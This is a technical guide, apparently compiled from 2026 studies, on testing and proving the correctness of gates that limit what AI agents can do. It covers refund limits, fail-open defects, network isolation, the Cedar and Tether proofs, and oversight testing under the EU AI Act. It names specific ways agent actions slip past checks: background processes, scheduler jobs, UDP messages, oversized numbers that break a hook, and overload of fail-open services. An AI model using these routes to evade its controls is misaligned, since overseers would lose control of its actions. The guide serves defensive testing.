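**Testers should submit forbidden actions without the model.** If a tester asks the agent to overpay a customer and the model declines, the gate isn't tested. The tester should instead send the tool call straight to the gate. After refunds of €400 and €350, a refund of €300 must fail and one of €250 must succeed. Without the second case, a gate that blocks every refund would pass. The tester should then check the payment service's records, because a gate can report a refusal even when the payment goes through.

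*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) automates tests of this kind by replaying 15 fixed actions with no model involved. Before each run, it submits a forbidden action and starts only if the checker refuses it, since a checker that is still starting up would spoil the results. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happens. In one set-up, the harness checked permissions and a gateway checked traffic to the tools. Together they covered every tool call, but 8 of the 15 actions took effect without any check.

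ActPlane, the kernel-level system described earlier, also missed 8 of the 15, including all seven tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes an agent's action can take and conclude that five escape every check outside the kernel. These include programs that keep running after a tool call ends and jobs handed to a scheduler. The researchers tested only four of the routes, so most of that conclusion rests on analysis.

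Testers should include absurd values as well as plausible ones. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, sent the same cases through four checkpoints that all query one decision service. One rule allowed at most 100 search results. Three checkpoints forwarded a request for 10³⁰ results to the service, which denied it. The fourth, a hook in a coding agent, couldn't convert the number and never queried the service. In a fail-closed session, the hook refused the call but left no record of a decision. In a fail-open session, nothing stopped the call. Any whole number from 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) upwards had this effect. The handwritten cases missed the defect, but 5 of 1,360 generated cases exposed it.

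The tester stops the gate and requests a permitted €10 refund by every known route. If any payment arrives, either that route bypasses the gate or the harness fails open. The tester should also freeze the gate, slow it down and overload it.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, injected such faults into a decision service that must save a record of each decision before it answers. Over 17,810 calls through the client software, under three kinds of fault, no call with a fail-closed setting ran without a recorded approval. However, the product fails open by default. Each of the service's worker processes also turns away requests once it is handling 64, and the client treats this like a breakdown. Under the default setting, an agent might therefore get some requests through unchecked by sending enough at once.

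The tester feeds the system **stale or false state** by delaying the ledger, sending two refunds together, setting the agent's clock a day ahead and presenting an expired approval. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) gave agent runtimes actions whose authorisation was invalid or out of date. A fail-open runtime carried out all 100, and a fail-closed one carried out none.

Crashes partway through an action also leave false state behind. Xu ran 200 trials in which a crash or a repeated request could make an action happen twice. Simple runtimes repeated the action in 117 of them. A runtime that logged every action and gave it a unique identity repeated none. When Xu removed the step that checks the target system for what happened before the crash, the runtime still repeated no actions, but the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 trials. If the action were a refund, nobody would know whether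 the customer had been paid or whether the counter was right.

Testing can show who is able to falsify the rule's inputs, but not that the inputs will stay true. The tester should therefore use the agent's account to try to change every input the rule relies on, as well as the limit and the gate's program.

**Testers should confirm from outside that closed connections are closed.** In Anthropic's evaluations, networks described as closed were open, so the setup notes aren't enough. The tester sets up a server, tries to reach it from the agent's machine by name and by numeric address, and then reads the server's log. The log matters because a firewall may block the replies but let the outgoing message through, which is enough to leak data. The tester should also try several protocols. Because of a documented gap in its coverage, ActPlane missed a message sent by UDP, which transmits data without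 first opening a connection.

**All the tests should be repeated after each change of model, tool or permission.** An exact gate's verdicts don't depend on the model, but a new model may try routes that the old one never used. The tests should also be repeated after routine system updates, which could remove the check. ActPlane, for example, failed to load on two of the kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

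When the rules change, software can compare the old and new versions. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount that excludes limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition looks stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar's analysis tool reports that the new rules are more permissive.

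### Checking that the tests would notice a fault

A test suite that has never failed may be unable to detect faults. Engineers check this by planting a fault and rerunning the tests. In the study of decision records, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before safely saving it, then crashed the database. The tests detected seven lost decisions over five runs. The log's built-in integrity check still passed every time, because it verifies only the links between the remaining entries, and the lost entries were the newest.

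Planted faults can also show what the tests should compare. In the study of four checkpoints, some of the faults dropped an argument from the request. In 97 of 217 such cases the decision was unchanged, and the tests caught the fault only because they also compared the recorded request. Shaw also made hundreds of small changes to the code that evaluates the rules, and a quarter of the altered versions that loaded passed every test. Some of those changes may not have affected behaviour, so a quarter is an upper limit on the share of faults the tests missed.

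### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose that the gate fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*.

If a system completes n independent trials without violating the constraint, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. That is much weaker than showing that the system cannot violate the constraint, because a system that fails 0.1% of the time is likely to fail at least once in 1,000 tasks. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

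The trials also have to be independent. Because an exact gate is deterministic, submitting one refund 3,000 times in the same state amounts to a single trial. Shaw's fault tests of the decision service included 155,946 requests, and every decision that a client received was in the record. If the requests were independent trials, they would bound the rate of missing decisions at about 0.002%. But each fault affected many requests in the same run, so it is safer to count the 70 runs, which only bound the share of runs with a missing decision at about 4%. Shaw repeated each kind of fault five times, and a fault that lost decisions in 45% of runs would still have a 5% chance of passing all five.

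The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the tester draws refund amounts at random between €1 and €2,000, no number of trials will expose a fault that appears only at amounts of 2⁵³ or more, which an attacker has good reason to try.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every input, including those no tester would think of. But it applies to a mathematical description of the checker, and somebody has to show that the description matches the running system.

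The developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, modeled it in Lean, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. They proved, among other things, that Cedar denies a request if any "forbid" rule matches it or if no "permit" rule does, and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

They also proved that a rule set accepted by Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as a reference to a field that doesn't exist. Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, so a "forbid" rule that misspells the name of the refund amount has no effect, and a broad "permit" rule could let the refund through. The validator catches the misspelling before anyone uses the rule.

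The program that customers run is separate from the model, written in Rust, and about nine times as long. Nobody has proved it correct, but the developers compare it with the model every day on millions of random inputs. The proofs exposed four bugs and the random tests another 21, but Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine that the random tests missed. In one case, the tests never triggered an error in the operator that decides whether a user belongs to a group.

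Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, extend machine-checked proof to rules that depend on earlier actions, which Cedar doesn't record. Suppose that an agent may upload a status report but not a sensitive inventory. If it copies the inventory over the report, the same upload command that was harmless a minute ago must now fail. Tether handles each command as follows:

1. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds any outgoing network requests.
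2. It records the command's calls to the kernel and translates them into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload".
3. It checks these actions against the rules and passes labels such as "sensitive" from file to file as data moves.
4. It keeps the file changes and forwards the requests only if the rules allow every action so far.

The proofs concern the third step. For any set of rules, they show that extra permissive rules can't override a denial, that nothing can bypass a rule set marked as required, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a refused action leaves the labels and privileges unchanged. They also establish seven properties of one particular policy with 24 rules, for sequences of actions of any length. For example, secret data never reaches an agent that started without any, and an agent can't gain administrator rights after reading untrusted data. A language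 model drafted the proofs of these seven properties, but Lean checked them, so their correctness doesn't depend on the model's reliability.

All this assumes that the kernel, the tracing software, the disposable file system, the network proxy and Lean work correctly. It also assumes that the second step translates every command correctly, which the researchers could test but not prove. Early versions missed hard links, which give one file a second name. In tests with an AI agent told to break through, the share of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

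On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's auto mode, with its default rules, blocked 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. The comparison includes only runs whose actions Tether can model, which excludes background programs, database queries, and attacks that consist of writing bad code in a permitted file. The researchers also refined their rules by running them on benchmark recordings, so new tasks could produce more errors.

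For 344 trials without a failure, the 3/*n* upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.9%, but 199 of the attacks came from a benchmark with only four kinds of malicious task, so those attacks are far from independent.

Sistla and colleagues don't report how much delay Tether adds per command. They say only that their tracing tool slowed the experiments and that a faster one could replace it. Cedar's production program takes a median of 10 microseconds per decision, but it is given the facts it needs, whereas Tether has to run the command to find out what the command does.

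### What to measure once the gate is in use

The number of **false blocks** is the hardest figure to obtain, because somebody has to judge whether each blocked action was permitted. The company should do this for each rule separately, because accuracy can vary widely between rules. In Reddy and colleagues' audit, one airline gate was always right and another was almost always wrong. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the AWS agent gateway has a log-only mode that records what a rule would decide without enforcing it. Running a rule in this mode for a week lets the company count false blocks before the rule interrupts anyone. The old protection has to stay on during that week, because the new rule isn't yet stopping anything.

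*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) measures how often guards against stale data block an action that is still harmless after the data changes. It also cites a test in which generic monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

A block can be correct even when it leaves a task unfinished. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) simulated 400 missions, and in 79 of them no permitted route led to the goal, so the correct result was to refuse and let the mission fail. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

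**Delay** comes mostly from the software around the rules. Shaw's four checkpoints took a median of 39.5 to 91.8 milliseconds per decision on a laptop, thousands of times as long as Cedar needs to evaluate its rules. The company should track the slowest decisions as well as the median, since a decision that exceeds the time limit counts as a breakdown.

Counting **refusals per rule** can reveal a rule that has stopped working. If a rule has produced no refusals for months, the agent may never have tried the forbidden action, or an update may have disconnected the check. Submitting one forbidden test action a week shows whether the check still works. A sudden rise in refusals may mean an attack, a new model that behaves differently, or a rule that no longer fits the work.

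**Exceptions granted** are most informative when compared with refusals. If managers lift a limit in 40 of every 50 cases where the gate refuses, they may have stopped reading the requests, or the limit may be wrong. The company should also list every temporary exception that is still active.

These counts should come from the systems where the actions take effect. In Shaw's fault tests, 287 requests had decisions that were recorded but never reached the client, so a recorded approval doesn't prove that the approved action took place.

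### Testing human oversight for the law

A stop button is fairly easy to test. A tester can press it at different stages of the work and measure how long the system takes to reach a safe state. But Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also covers what the people overseeing the system understand, and whether they stay aware of their tendency to trust it.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test human oversight. In one, an auditor uses a checklist with items such as "the overseer has received adequate training". This takes little effort, but an organisation can satisfy every item while its overseers miss most errors. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, every tester had the chance to refuse a dangerous command, which would satisfy a checklist, but few refused.

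That experiment uses the other method, which is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and specialist skill, and the result may not hold in another workplace. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the experiment, and whether it should do so after a software update or a change of staff. Some decisions have no agreed right answer to test against. For example, an overseer who must catch unfair hiring decisions needs a definition of fairness, and the common definitions conflict.

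Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that small firms may avoid AI because they can't tell whether they comply.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications, and lists human oversight among the subjects still in development. The single draft that AESIA's guide mentioned has since been split. Part 1 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, now covers only logging.

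The German standards institute DIN published a separate draft on human oversight in August, as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft has clauses on testing for automation bias, on the time a person has to react, and on overriding outputs, reversing them and bringing the system to a safe state. Another clause covers systems in which a person cannot technically intervene in real time. For these, a limit set in advance may be the only form of oversight that acts soon enough. DIN accepted public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.
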